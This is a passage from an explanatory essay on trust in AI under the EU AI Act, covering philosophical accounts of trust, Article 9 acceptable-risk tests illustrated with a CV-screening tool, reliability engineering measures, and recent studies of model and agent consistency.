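Jacovi and colleagues disagree with Ryan less than it first appears. They limit their account to systems to which the user attributes intentions, and accept that trust in other machines can count as reliance. Under both accounts, then, a recruiter who regards the screening tool as software merely relies on it. Jacovi and colleagues also chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. Ferrario, drawing on Hawley, proposes a "trustworthiness profile" made up of documented commitments. This also implies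 obligations on people or companies, because only they can make the commitments that a system meets.

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh offers a different reply to Ryan's third and fourth premises, which are about AI itself. He argues that people can have "quasi-trust" in machines that appear to them as social partners, whatever happens inside the machines. Ryan calls this misplaced trust, and O'Neill's standard supports him if the user's confidence depends on the machine appearing to care. *Trustworthy AI* adds that a theory based on goodwill could in principle allow for trustworthy AI if a machine ever had goodwill. Ryan wrote about systems built for specific tasks. Today's language models can do far more, but that does not by itself give them feelings or make them answerable for harm.

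That leaves the view that the real object of trust is the provider, or the authority that supervises it. Ryan agrees, arguing that an airline passenger who gets bad service can reasonably resent the company without blaming any one employee. But according to *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023), Hawley thought that the distinction between trust and reliance does not carry over to groups. If that is right, people may only rely on companies, much as they rely on software, and Ryan's advice to build trustworthy organisations faces the same objection as "trustworthy AI". Hawley's own theory suggests an answer, however. Companies make commitments when they sign contracts, publish promises and, under the Act, declare conformity in their own name, and a court can hold them to these commitments.

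### Dependable software and honest companies

Suppose a CV-screening tool misses only 2% of suitable applicants in every group and every year tested. Its provider sells it cheaply to learn how customers hire, because the provider secretly plans to start a recruitment agency that will compete with them.

Employers have good reason to rely on the tool's rankings, and in the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, the tool is trustworthy with respect to accuracy. The provider fails O'Neill's test of honesty, and Baier would say that it could betray the employers' trust. Under Hawley's account, whether the provider is trustworthy depends on what it promised. The plan breaks a commitment if the sales contract rules out any other use of hiring data. If the contract doesn't address other uses, the employers may have a grievance, but the provider has broken no promise.

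Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act set no requirements on a provider's motives for selling its product, though other laws, such as those on data protection and trade secrets, may limit what it does with the information. The hidden motive still matters for reliability because test results only show how the tool performed when it was tested. Once the agency opens, the provider could lose interest in maintaining the tool, or gain from making it worse. An employer who knew of the plan would ask for more frequent tests.

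By contrast, another provider might publish every fault it finds, answer questions frankly and warn buyers that its tool may give the same CV a score of 80 on Monday and 55 on Thursday. This company is honest, and if it promises no more than it delivers, it keeps its commitments in Hawley's sense. Its customers can trust what it tells them, including the warning that gives them a reason not to rely on the tool.

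The Act is stricter than Hawley here. The warning helps the provider meet its duty under Article 13 to inform deployers about the system's limits, but the system must still perform consistently under Article 15. A rejected applicant would probably prefer the first company's tool, while an employer deciding whose instructions to believe would prefer the second company.

### From regulation to trust to use

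The EU had an economic reason for making AI trustworthy. In its 2020 white paper, the European Commission wrote of AI that "trustworthiness is also a prerequisite for its uptake" (quoted in Bareis, *The trustification of AI*, 2024). The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Beyond Digital Pessimism* finds the same reasoning in EU digital law since the 2016 data protection regulation: laws prevent harm, people therefore embrace new services, and the market grows. Each step in this causal chain could fail separately.

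The AI Act's high-risk rules may not make AI more trustworthy. No one can yet measure their effect on error rates, because they do not start to apply until December 2027. Experience with other forms of accountability is mixed. In the lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill accepts that audits can deter bad conduct by exposing it, but gives examples of systems that did damage, such as school assessments that distorted the teaching they were supposed to measure. Elsewhere, O'Neill quotes a midwife who said the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. These examples show how rules can backfire, but not how often they do. The risk for the AI Act is that a provider improves its documentation without changing its software.

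In the lecture, O'Neill says that over twenty or thirty years of growing accountability, polls generally reported falling public trust in the people held to account. This would count against the idea that people trust AI because it has become trustworthy. In the talk on rebuilding trust, however, O'Neill says that polls over time give little evidence of a decline, which weakens the lecture's claim. Journalists and politicians scored badly twenty years earlier and still did, while judges and nurses scored well throughout. Even a clear decline would not show that accountability had caused it, since scandals might have produced both the new rules and the distrust.

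Experiments on users give more direct evidence that trust can fail to match a system's quality. Jacovi and colleagues cite work by Ghassemi and others in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. They also cite an experiment by Kaur and others in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust in models whose mathematics they partly understood. Both studies concern how a system is presented, and neither tested the effect of a law or a certificate. But if an interface can raise confidence on its own, a certificate might too.

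The most recent evidence comes from a trial of AI for credit decisions, described in *Technology and (Dis)Trust* (Bogucki, Fedorczyk and colleagues, 2025). Drawing on interviews with developers, researchers and banking partners in the trial, Bogucki concludes that trust grew when loan officers could question the system's recommendation and the system could explain or adjust it. Neither legal compliance nor transparency alone produced that trust. The interviewees were helping to build or test the system, so the finding may not hold for borrowers, who have no chance to question it in this way.

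Jacovi and colleagues propose a procedure that could test a label such as the CE marking. A researcher measures how much people trust a system, secretly makes the system better or worse, and measures their trust again. If their trust rises and falls with the system's quality, it is warranted. To test a label, the researcher could give recruiters a good screening tool and a poor one, each with and without the marking. If the marking raised trust in both tools equally, it would help sell the poor one. Asking people whether a label reassures them cannot detect this problem, because a misleading label also reassures them.

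The CE marking is useful evidence of a tool's quality only if poor tools do not get it. Providers of recruitment software affix the marking after assessing their own products. Authorities can request the technical file needed to judge a tool, but job applicants never see it. O'Neill describes the same problem in other fields, where a system of accountability may improve conduct without helping non-experts decide whom to trust.

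Ryan reports two surveys of attitudes to AI from before the Act, but their results do not show whether people use AI because they trust it. In 2018 the Pew Research Center asked 979 technology experts, business leaders and activists about the future of AI, and 63% expected it to leave people better off. In a survey of 1,000 Americans that the investment firm Blumberg Capital published in 2019, half said they were fearful of AI. Neither figure measures who went on to use it, which may depend on whether they needed it or an employer required it.

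Use is poor evidence of trust because people may have no alternative, like the customers who keep buying from Baier's shop. Job applicants have even less choice, because the employer chooses the screening tool. The Commission's premise therefore fits consumer products, where the buyer is also the person at risk, better than it fits most of the uses listed in Annex III. In those uses, uptake depends on whether the employer, bank or public authority trusts the system, and these organisations may care more about its price than about errors that affect other people.

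Greater use of AI is also a doubtful measure of a regulation's success. Jacovi and colleagues note that people misuse a system when they trust it more than it deserves and leave it unused when they trust it less. A regulation that kept hospitals from buying a dangerous triage system would be successful even though it reduced use.

### Trust displaced from people to products

Some legal scholars criticise the Act's approach to trust. In *Technology and (Dis)Trust*, Unver argues that the Act replaces trust between people, and between people and institutions, with product compliance. Unver fears a widening gap between the "engineered" trust that standards, audits and certificates are supposed to create and the trust that users experience. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) make the related criticism that the Act treats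 trustworthiness as a matter of acceptable risk.

Angel, who shares the objection, contrasts AI with two fields where trust concerned companies. Privacy scholars have long argued that companies holding personal data should owe their users duties of loyalty, as lawyers do to clients. Until recently, online platforms largely governed themselves through "trust and safety" teams that moderated content. Angel wants regulators to examine the whole system in which companies develop and spread AI, including monopolies and the manipulation of citizens. Angel does not simply want to move trust back to companies, because critics had already objected that the earlier debate about loyal companies made corporate power look legitimate.

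Unver and Angel make conceptual arguments, and neither measures whether people feel more alienated by a certified system than by an uncertified one. The criticism is strongest where the Act requires the least of institutions. A hospital patient's trust depends on doctors and hospital managers as well as the software, which is why *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and Trust* proposes a separate bill of rights for AI in healthcare.

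Toscano gives a reason to welcome the Act's impersonal approach, arguing that EU law should start from institutionalised distrust of the companies that build and use AI, especially at work. Transparency rules, audits and human oversight then give people grounds to accept decisions without having to believe in anyone's good intentions. This argument applies well to Potter's employer, whose staff do not need to trust it if the sanctions work. It applies less well where the Act relies on the provider's own claims, as it does when a maker of recruitment software assesses its own compliance.

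Unver's remedy is public participation, through citizens' panels on AI oversight and places for civil society groups in standard-setting and certification. Job applicants on such a panel could argue that a hiring tool should not miss 5% of suitable candidates. The Act now leaves it largely to the provider to decide what miss rate is acceptable. The applicants would still need someone to test whether the tool actually missed 5% or, say, 15%.

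## Acceptable risk

The provider of a CV-screening tool sets the tool's acceptable miss rate as part of a risk management system, which Article 9 of the AI Act requires. This system is a documented process that starts during design and continues as long as the tool is in use.

The Act's definition of risk gives no formula for combining the probability of harm with its severity. One common method is to multiply the two. If a fault in triage software delays one patient in ten by an hour, the expected delay is six minutes per patient. Multiplication works here because all the harm is measured in one unit, time. To compare an hour's delay with a death, or a missed job interview with a breach of privacy, somebody must first decide how much worse one is than the other.

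### The steps of Article 9

The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online edition of the text as it stood after the July 2026 amendment, contains these steps:

1. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
2. It estimates and evaluates the risks of that use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone outside the top twenty without reading their applications.
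3. After sale, it evaluates any further risks that appear in its monitoring data.
4. It eliminates or reduces risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", adds safeguards against those it cannot eliminate, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training.
5. It judges whether the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after these measures, is acceptable.

The provider must make this last judgement for each hazard and for the system as a whole, because small risks add up. If a tool has ten independent faults that each affect 1% of applicants, it treats almost 10% of applicants wrongly.

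Paragraph 3 of Article 9 limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, this excludes a risk that nobody can reasonably reduce, however serious it is. Few risks would be excluded, though, since a warning to deployers reduces most of them a little. The article is also inconsistent about misuse. Paragraph 2 ties the provider's measures to the risks of intended use, while paragraph 5 requires the provider to reduce all the risks it has evaluated, including those of misuse, so a cautious provider would address both kinds of risk.

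Paragraph 8 requires the provider to set its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing, so it cannot wait for the result before deciding what is good enough. The Act does not specify these metrics or thresholds, whereas parts of safety engineering set numerical targets for failure rates. It also does not specify how certain the provider must be that its system meets the thresholds. Suppose the company allows its tool to miss 5% of suitable applicants, tests it on 100 of them and finds that it misses four. The result is below the limit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 10% because the sample is so small. If the tool missed 4% of 2,000 suitable applicants, the upper end would fall to about 5%.

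### Two tests of how much is enough

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traced this phrase to EU law on medical devices, where the Commission had interpreted it strictly. In 2010 the Commission objected to a risk management standard that let manufacturers weigh the cost of a safety measure against its benefit. The standards body then clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations". The industry group for notified bodies reported that manufacturers no longer knew where to stop reducing risks, and some consultants advised their clients to keep cost calculations in a separate document.

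The current medical devices regulation is milder. It defines "as far as possible" as reducing risk without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The Commission's AI proposal copied the phrase but left out the definition.

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed another test, under which the remaining risk had to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". Providers would reduce risks as far as technically feasible, consult experts and outside stakeholders where relevant, and weigh safety measures against the system's benefits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred this version because courts already apply a similar test in negligence cases, where they consider how likely and severe the harm was, what precautions would have cost, and how much less useful those precautions would have made the activity. For example, a speed limit of five kilometres per hour would make driving much safer,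 but cars would lose most of their usefulness.

In the final text, legislators replaced "as far as possible" with Parliament's "technically feasible", but they dropped the word "reasonably" and the references to outside stakeholders and the weighing of benefits. They took the limit in paragraph 3 from the draft by the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

Lawyers can therefore argue for either test. Feasibility depends on what engineers can do, regardless of cost, which favours the strict reading. But paragraph 2 asks only for "appropriate and targeted" measures, and Article 1 lists support for innovation among the Act's aims. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis.

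Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the final text as taking a middle position, which safety engineers call "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this test, a provider may leave out a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had suggested the test as a compromise during the negotiations. However, Article 9 does not mention gross disproportion, and the Commission rejected the same test for medical devices, so a court could adopt or reject Teichmann's reading.

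### A screening tool with two possible repairs

Suppose the CV-screening tool misses 9% of suitable applicants who have had a career break. Its customers receive applications from 10,000 such people each year. The company could retrain the tool on rebalanced data. It could then collect a large new set of CVs and build a second model to check the first.

| | Retraining | New data and second model |
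|---|---|---|
| Cost | €50,000 | €4 million |
| Change in miss rate | 9% to 5% | 5% to 4.8% |
| Fewer people missed over five years | 2,000 | 100 |
| Cost per person | €25 | €40,000 |

If the company must reduce risk as far as possible, it has to make both repairs. Under a test of reasonableness, it can compare the cost of each repair with the harm it prevents. Suppose a wrongly rejected applicant loses €10,000 on average. Retraining is clearly worthwhile, but the second model costs four times as much as the harm it prevents, so the company can leave it out. Under Teichmann's reading, the company would have to argue that a cost of four times the harm is "grossly" disproportionate, and it might lose. A literal reading of the final text favours making both repairs, since both are technically feasible.

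The reasonableness test is sometimes stricter than a requirement to reduce risk as far as possible. If no known method could bring the miss rate for these applicants below 30%, a company that had tried everything would have reduced the risk as far as possible. A court weighing the risk against the benefits could still find it unacceptable for a tool that only saves recruiters a few hours. Article 9 can lead to the same result, because it requires that the residual risk be acceptable as well as reduced as far as feasible.

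Whether repairing the second model is worthwhile depends heavily on the figure of €10,000 per rejection. At €50,000, that repair would be worthwhile too. The Act does not provide such a figure. The company that chooses it would also pay for the repair, while the applicants would bear the loss if the company decided against repairing the model.

What counts as acceptable risk can also change over time, because providers must take the state of the art into account. Teichmann argues that acceptable risk therefore shrinks as methods improve, so that a provider can no longer call a bias acceptable once there is an established way to remove it. This holds if industry practice only gets better. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point to Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepts to avoid losing ground to OpenAI. If the practice of leading companies defines the state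 of the art, commercial pressure could also loosen the standard.

### The objection that acceptable risk is too thin

Laux and colleagues object to using acceptable risk as the measure of trustworthiness at all. They wrote about the 2021 proposal and concentrated on AI in public services, but most of their argument applies to the final Act as well:

1. The Act treats an AI system as trustworthy when its risks are acceptable.
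2. Providers and technical experts decide which risks are acceptable.
3. Well-placed trust depends on more than their decision, including on the institutions that use and check the system.
4. The Act's notion of trustworthiness is therefore too thin.

The structure of the Act supports the claim that it equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. It bans practices whose risks are unacceptable and allows high-risk systems whose residual risks are acceptable. Providers must also keep logs and enable human oversight, even if they show that a risk is low. But the recitals also describe these duties as ways of mitigating risk.

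Laux and colleagues' claim about who decides which risks are acceptable has become stronger since they made it, because legislators dropped Parliament's reference to outside stakeholders. A Cambridge handbook chapter, *The European Union’s AI Act*, likewise criticises the Act for delegating critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight. A provider also has a financial interest in judging its own risks leniently.

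The claim about trust calls for caution. Laux and colleagues reviewed 71 papers on trust and AI in the public sector. In one experiment, Japanese respondents trusted a government chatbot less on parental support than on sorting waste. None of the empirical studies they examined closely had participants from the EU, and Laux and colleagues do not generalise from the results. Such studies also measure whether people trust a system, while the conclusion is about whether it deserves trust.

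Laux and colleagues support the conclusion better when they argue that most citizens cannot check a provider's tests, so citizens' trust is well placed only if somebody impartial checks the provider and keeps checking. They therefore see trustworthiness as a continuing process, which a label given before sale cannot establish. The Act partly provides for this by requiring providers to monitor their systems in use, but it leaves much of the checking to the providers themselves.

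Like Unver, Laux and colleagues favour public participation, and would give non-experts a part in assessing risks. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* gives the example of laypeople on a risk assessment board. Laux and colleagues also want independent auditors, and warn that notified bodies may favour the providers who choose and pay them. They acknowledge that laypeople lack technical knowledge, but suggest that laypeople can judge how experts behave, for instance whether the experts accept outside review. For the CV-screening tool, a lay board could help decide how much a wrongful rejection matters, which determines whether the company must build the second model.

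Defenders of the Act can reply that regulators can check risk but cannot create trust by law. Laux and colleagues agree with O'Neill that nobody can produce trust directly, but add that law can enforce trustworthiness through audits and sanctions. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* observes that the Act sets no explicit policy goal for human trust. According to *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, risk controls and certification serve as proxies for trustworthiness, so people who cannot inspect a system can rely on the work of those who can. On this view, a thin notion of trustworthiness has the advantage that authorities can enforce it.

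This is a good answer to anyone who expects the Act to make people trust AI, but it does not justify letting providers decide which risks other people must bear. Legislators could change that without legislating trust, for example by restoring Parliament's clause on outside stakeholders.

### Fundamental rights on a scale of risk

Article 9 applies the same steps to fundamental rights as to health and safety. This makes sense for some of those steps. A provider can count how often its hiring tool misses applicants with career breaks, and most people would agree that losing a job is worse than getting a late reply. EU law also permits proportionate limits on many rights, so judges already consider how serious an interference is.

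A low probability does not make a violation lawful. If an employer rejects one applicant in 10,000 because of ethnic origin, that applicant has suffered unlawful discrimination, even if the other 9,999 decisions were fair. Some rights cannot be balanced against other interests. Laux and colleagues note that the 2019 guidelines treat human dignity as absolute and advise against going ahead with a system when no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

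Even an exact error rate may not settle whether a risk is legally acceptable. A miss rate of 9% for applicants with career breaks and 4% for everyone else could be indirect sex discrimination if most applicants with career breaks are women. That depends partly on whether the employer has a legitimate aim and pursues it by appropriate and necessary means, so a court would examine the reason for the gap as well as its size. Teichmann judges residual harm by both legal standards and numbers, and expects systematic discrimination to count as unacceptable.

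A provider could combine the two approaches by first ruling out designs that would treat people unlawfully and then comparing the rest by probability and severity. The first step would still require probabilities, because no developer can guarantee that a tool will never contribute to a discriminatory decision. A provider can use the scale to find the most urgent problems and choose between designs, but not to justify a violation of someone's rights on the grounds that it is rare.

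### The draft standard on risk management

In May 2026 the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC submitted a draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, to their members for comment. The standard would create a presumption of conformity only after CEN and CENELEC adopt it and the Official Journal cites it.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It mainly adds procedure to Article 9. The draft has separate processes for setting criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. It also covers management responsibilities, staff competence, test plans, the order in which to apply risk controls, and a file that records the work.

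The draft defines the state of the art as what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice", which need not include the latest research. If hardly any competitor builds a second model, the company with the CV-screening tool could therefore argue that good practice does not require one, even though it is technically feasible.

CEN-CENELEC based the draft on product-safety methods and added an annex on fundamental rights. It covers differences in how the law protects these rights, as well as how to set acceptability criteria for interferences with them. Another annex covers the objective evidence behind a provider's criteria. Both annexes are informative, so they offer guidance but impose no requirements.

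Two companies could therefore follow the same standard and set different limits, one allowing its tool to miss 2% of suitable applicants and the other 10%. Because the standard gives no figure, an authority that considered 10% too high would have to show that the company's criteria, or its evidence for them, did not justify the limit.

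## Reliability in engineering

A provider of CV-screening software has to show that its tool does not exceed the miss rate the provider has decided to accept. Engineers who build reactors and aircraft controls face the same task. They measure reliability, which is the probability that a system performs as required for a stated time under stated conditions.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies this definition to AI. It holds that a claim of reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. For AI, defining failure can be the hardest part. Operators notice when an emergency valve stays shut, but usually nobody notices when a CV-screening tool rejects a suitable applicant, because the employer never sees that person work. The tool may therefore go a year without known failures only because nobody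 looked for any.

### Failure rate and probability of failure on demand

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that the right reliability measure depends on how people use the system. The failure rate, λ, is the expected number of failures per hour of operation, and it suits a system that controls something continuously, such as an aircraft in flight. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a system fails when it has to act. It suits a system that may stand idle for years, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. Triage and CV-screening tools are closer to the shutdown system, since each patient or application is a separate demand.

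If the failure rate is constant, the reliability over t hours is

R(t) = exp(−λt)

The formula follows from dividing the t hours into many short intervals of length d. The chance of no failure in one interval is 1 − λd, and the chance of no failure in all t/d intervals is (1 − λd) raised to the power t/d. As the intervals shrink, this approaches exp(−λt). A controller that fails on average once in 10,000 hours has a 90% chance of running for 1,000 hours without failure and a 37% chance of running for 10,000.

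Reliability is simpler to calculate when a system handles separate demands. A triage tool that misses 3% of urgent patients has a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of ranking the next twenty urgent patients correctly.

Software fails when an input triggers a mistake in its design, not because it wears out as a pump does. A constant failure rate therefore means that such inputs arrive at a steady rate.

### Safety integrity levels

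IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical targets for reliability. The engineer estimates how often a hazard would cause harm without protection and decides how often such harm is tolerable. The protective system must reduce the first frequency to the second. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and one explosion in 5,000 years is tolerable. The relief system may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, a probability of 0.002, which puts it in safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

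| Level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A triage tool that misses 3% of urgent patients would have a failure rate within the range for SIL 1, the least demanding level, but that alone would not qualify it for SIL 1. The standard also prescribes how engineers must design and check a system. For software it relies mainly on those methods, because engineers can calculate the failure rate of a worn relay but not of a design mistake. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

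### What a test without failures can show

Suppose a system passes n trials in a row. If its true probability of failure is p, the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

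After 300 trials without failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%, because a system with a true failure rate of 1% would pass all 300 trials about one time in twenty. A single failure in the 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

Any provider can therefore show that it meets a modest target. To show a miss rate below 5%, it needs about 60 suitable applicants if its tool misses none of them, and more if it misses some. Showing that a system meets the upper limit of SIL 4 takes about 30,000 demands without failure, which is expensive but possible for software that runs quickly.

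For systems in continuous use, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 3/T failures per hour after T hours without failure. Demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours therefore requires three billion hours of testing without failure, which would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the system or 340 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

That target comes from civil aviation, where it applied to catastrophic failures. Littlewood and Strigini did not find it excessive, because they calculated that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over thirty years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The requirement they quoted did not apply the target to software faults.

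In a second calculation, Littlewood and Strigini found that an observer with no prior knowledge who sees t₀ hours without failure should believe there is a 50% chance of another t₀ hours without failure. An even chance of lasting a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing without failure, which is a third of the figure for 95% confidence but just as impractical. In the same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA also concluded, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that statistical methods could not establish such reliability without impractical amounts of testing.

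### Other evidence, and what engineers have proposed since

Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing goes on. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the estimated mean time to failure rose about 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that remain rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

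A developer's good record isn't enough evidence of such high reliability either. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes that is 90%, which is a fair reason for optimism but leaves a 10% chance that the next system won't be reliable enough, far more than one in a billion.

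Another idea is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. If two versions failed independently, each once in 1,000 demands, both would fail on the same demand once in a million. Experiments found a much smaller improvement, because some inputs are hard for all the teams.

Littlewood and John Rushby later worked on a design that partly avoids this problem. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how it pairs a complex program with one so simple that it may contain no relevant faults. Multiplying the probability that the complex program fails on a demand by the probability that the simple one is imperfect gives an upper limit on the probability that the pair fails on that demand. If both probabilities are one in 1,000, the limit is one in a million. The calculation doesn't require the two programs to fail independently,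 because a perfect program doesn't fail on any input, however hard. An assessor still has to justify the probability of imperfection and allow for doubts that affect both programs.

The design suits machines that have a simple safe state. For example, a learned system could propose a drug dose while a short conventional program blocks anything above a fixed maximum. The design is of little use in recruitment, because no short program can check whether the learned system has missed a good candidate.

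Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, which concentrates on conditions where failure is more likely. Testers can feed in damaged or hostile inputs, make other software time out, or run far more cases than would occur in normal use. These tests find faults sooner but do not by themselves give a failure rate. A lamp maker can burn bulbs at double voltage and calculate their normal life because the physical relationship between voltage and bulb life is known. Littlewood and Strigini saw no comparable measure of stress for software. A count of failures on hostile inputs is weak evidence of reliability in ordinary use unless testers know how often such inputs occur.

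### Independent trials, realistic conditions, an unchanged system

The bound of 3/n holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use, and the system does not change. Conventional software can violate these assumptions too, but systems that learn from data do so more easily.

Trials are independent if the result of one does not change the chances in another. Suppose the 300 CVs in a test come from 30 templates, ten from each, and the tool's output depends mainly on the template. The test is then closer to 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%. Failures in the field also cluster. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions on which self-driving cars under test in California left autonomous mode. The monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent events would produce at Waymo, and about three times at Pony AI. After they allowed for this,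 Waymo's apparent improvement over two years was indistinguishable from zero, but Pony AI's was still detectable.

Adding a second AI model as a check has the same problem as adding a second version of a program. Pan and colleagues report that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so multiplying their error rates does not reliably give the chance that both fail. If two screening tools each miss 5% of suitable applicants, an employer cannot assume that both miss only one suitable applicant in 400.

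Realistic test conditions matter because a system's failure rate depends on the setting in which it is used. The triage software in Ferrario's example missed 3% of familiar urgent cases and, in the illustration above, 10% of those with the new disease. Further tests on familiar cases, however many, would not have revealed the difference. With conventional software, an engineer can read the code to see which inputs it treats differently. A learned model can depend on features that nobody chose, such as the wording of a request or the layout of a CV, so the provider may not know which features of real use the test has to reproduce.

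Change is the hardest condition to handle for systems that providers retrain. Strictly, the count of failure-free trials returns to zero with each new version, because a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. If a triage tool sees 1,000 urgent patients a month and is updated monthly, the current version's record alone can never establish a miss rate below about 0.3%. Evidence from earlier versions still has some value, but someone has to argue that the update did not change the relevant behaviour. Pan and colleagues therefore treat evidence as expiring whenever the model, the documents it consults or its software tools change. The user may not control when these changes happen. In 2026, Google retired its model Gemini 3.5 Flash and routed requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a customer's test results for the old model did not describe the new one.

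### Average performance and consistency

Two tools can have the same average accuracy but be unreliable in different ways. Suppose each handles 90% of cases correctly. The first always succeeds on the same 90% and always fails on the rest, while the second has a 10% chance of failing on any case each time it runs. If each tool runs every case four times, the first gets 90% of cases right all four times, and the second only 66%. But the second gets almost every case right at least once, so repeating a case and taking the majority answer would make it more accurate but would not improve the first.

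In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this for 18 language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three slight variations. Every model answered every question six times. The researchers used the results to estimate how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it were asked each of the four questions in a family four times.

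The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Under the stricter requirement they averaged 86%. The gap was wider further down the ranking:

| Model | Correct on a single try | All sixteen answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

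Part of the drop is expected, since any system does worse when all sixteen answers have to be right. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were scattered at random, its 97.8% accuracy would produce sixteen correct answers only about 70% of the time. It does much better than that because it gets the same few questions wrong on nearly every attempt, which makes it closer to the steady tool than to the erratic one. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

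Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors in reading images, and extra computing time for reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Models from different companies also tended to fail on the same question. In one family of four question variations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation but almost always answered the other three correctly. Testing only those three would have revealed almost no errors.

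Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had already made at least one model fail, so these percentages are not error rates for everyday use. They also don't show that people are more reliable than the models. Individual volunteers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, a lower share than the best models achieved across the whole set, and nobody asked the volunteers to answer all four versions four times.

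### Reliability of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that acts through other software, for example by searching the web or changing a booking. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, devised twelve measures for agents, which they group under four headings:

- consistency: whether repeated runs of a task give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost
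- robustness: whether the agent copes with rephrased instructions, changed data formats and faults in its tools
- predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its success
- safety: how often it breaks rules and how much harm results

The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general research tasks and simulated airline customer service, running each task five times. The researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where possible, but results still varied because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they schedule the work. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks, although the agents' stated confidence did become more accurate. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did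 worse when the instructions were merely reworded.

Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" differently from engineers. They try to measure it separately from success, so an agent that fails a task every time scores as perfectly consistent on it. Their consistency formula for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)², which gives 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 at a 90% success rate and 0 at 50%. In the engineering sense, an agent that always fails has no reliability. A CV-screening tool that rejects every parent with a career break is also consistent, but it is worse for those parents than a tool that makes random errors. Consistency is useful alongside a success rate because it helps identify what kind of errors a system makes.

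The study's overall score deliberately excludes safety, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1% would otherwise have an excellent average. The study covers only two sets of tasks, and newer models have appeared since, so the slow progress it found may not have continued. Its case for repeating every test does not depend on progress being slow.

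### What proof can replace

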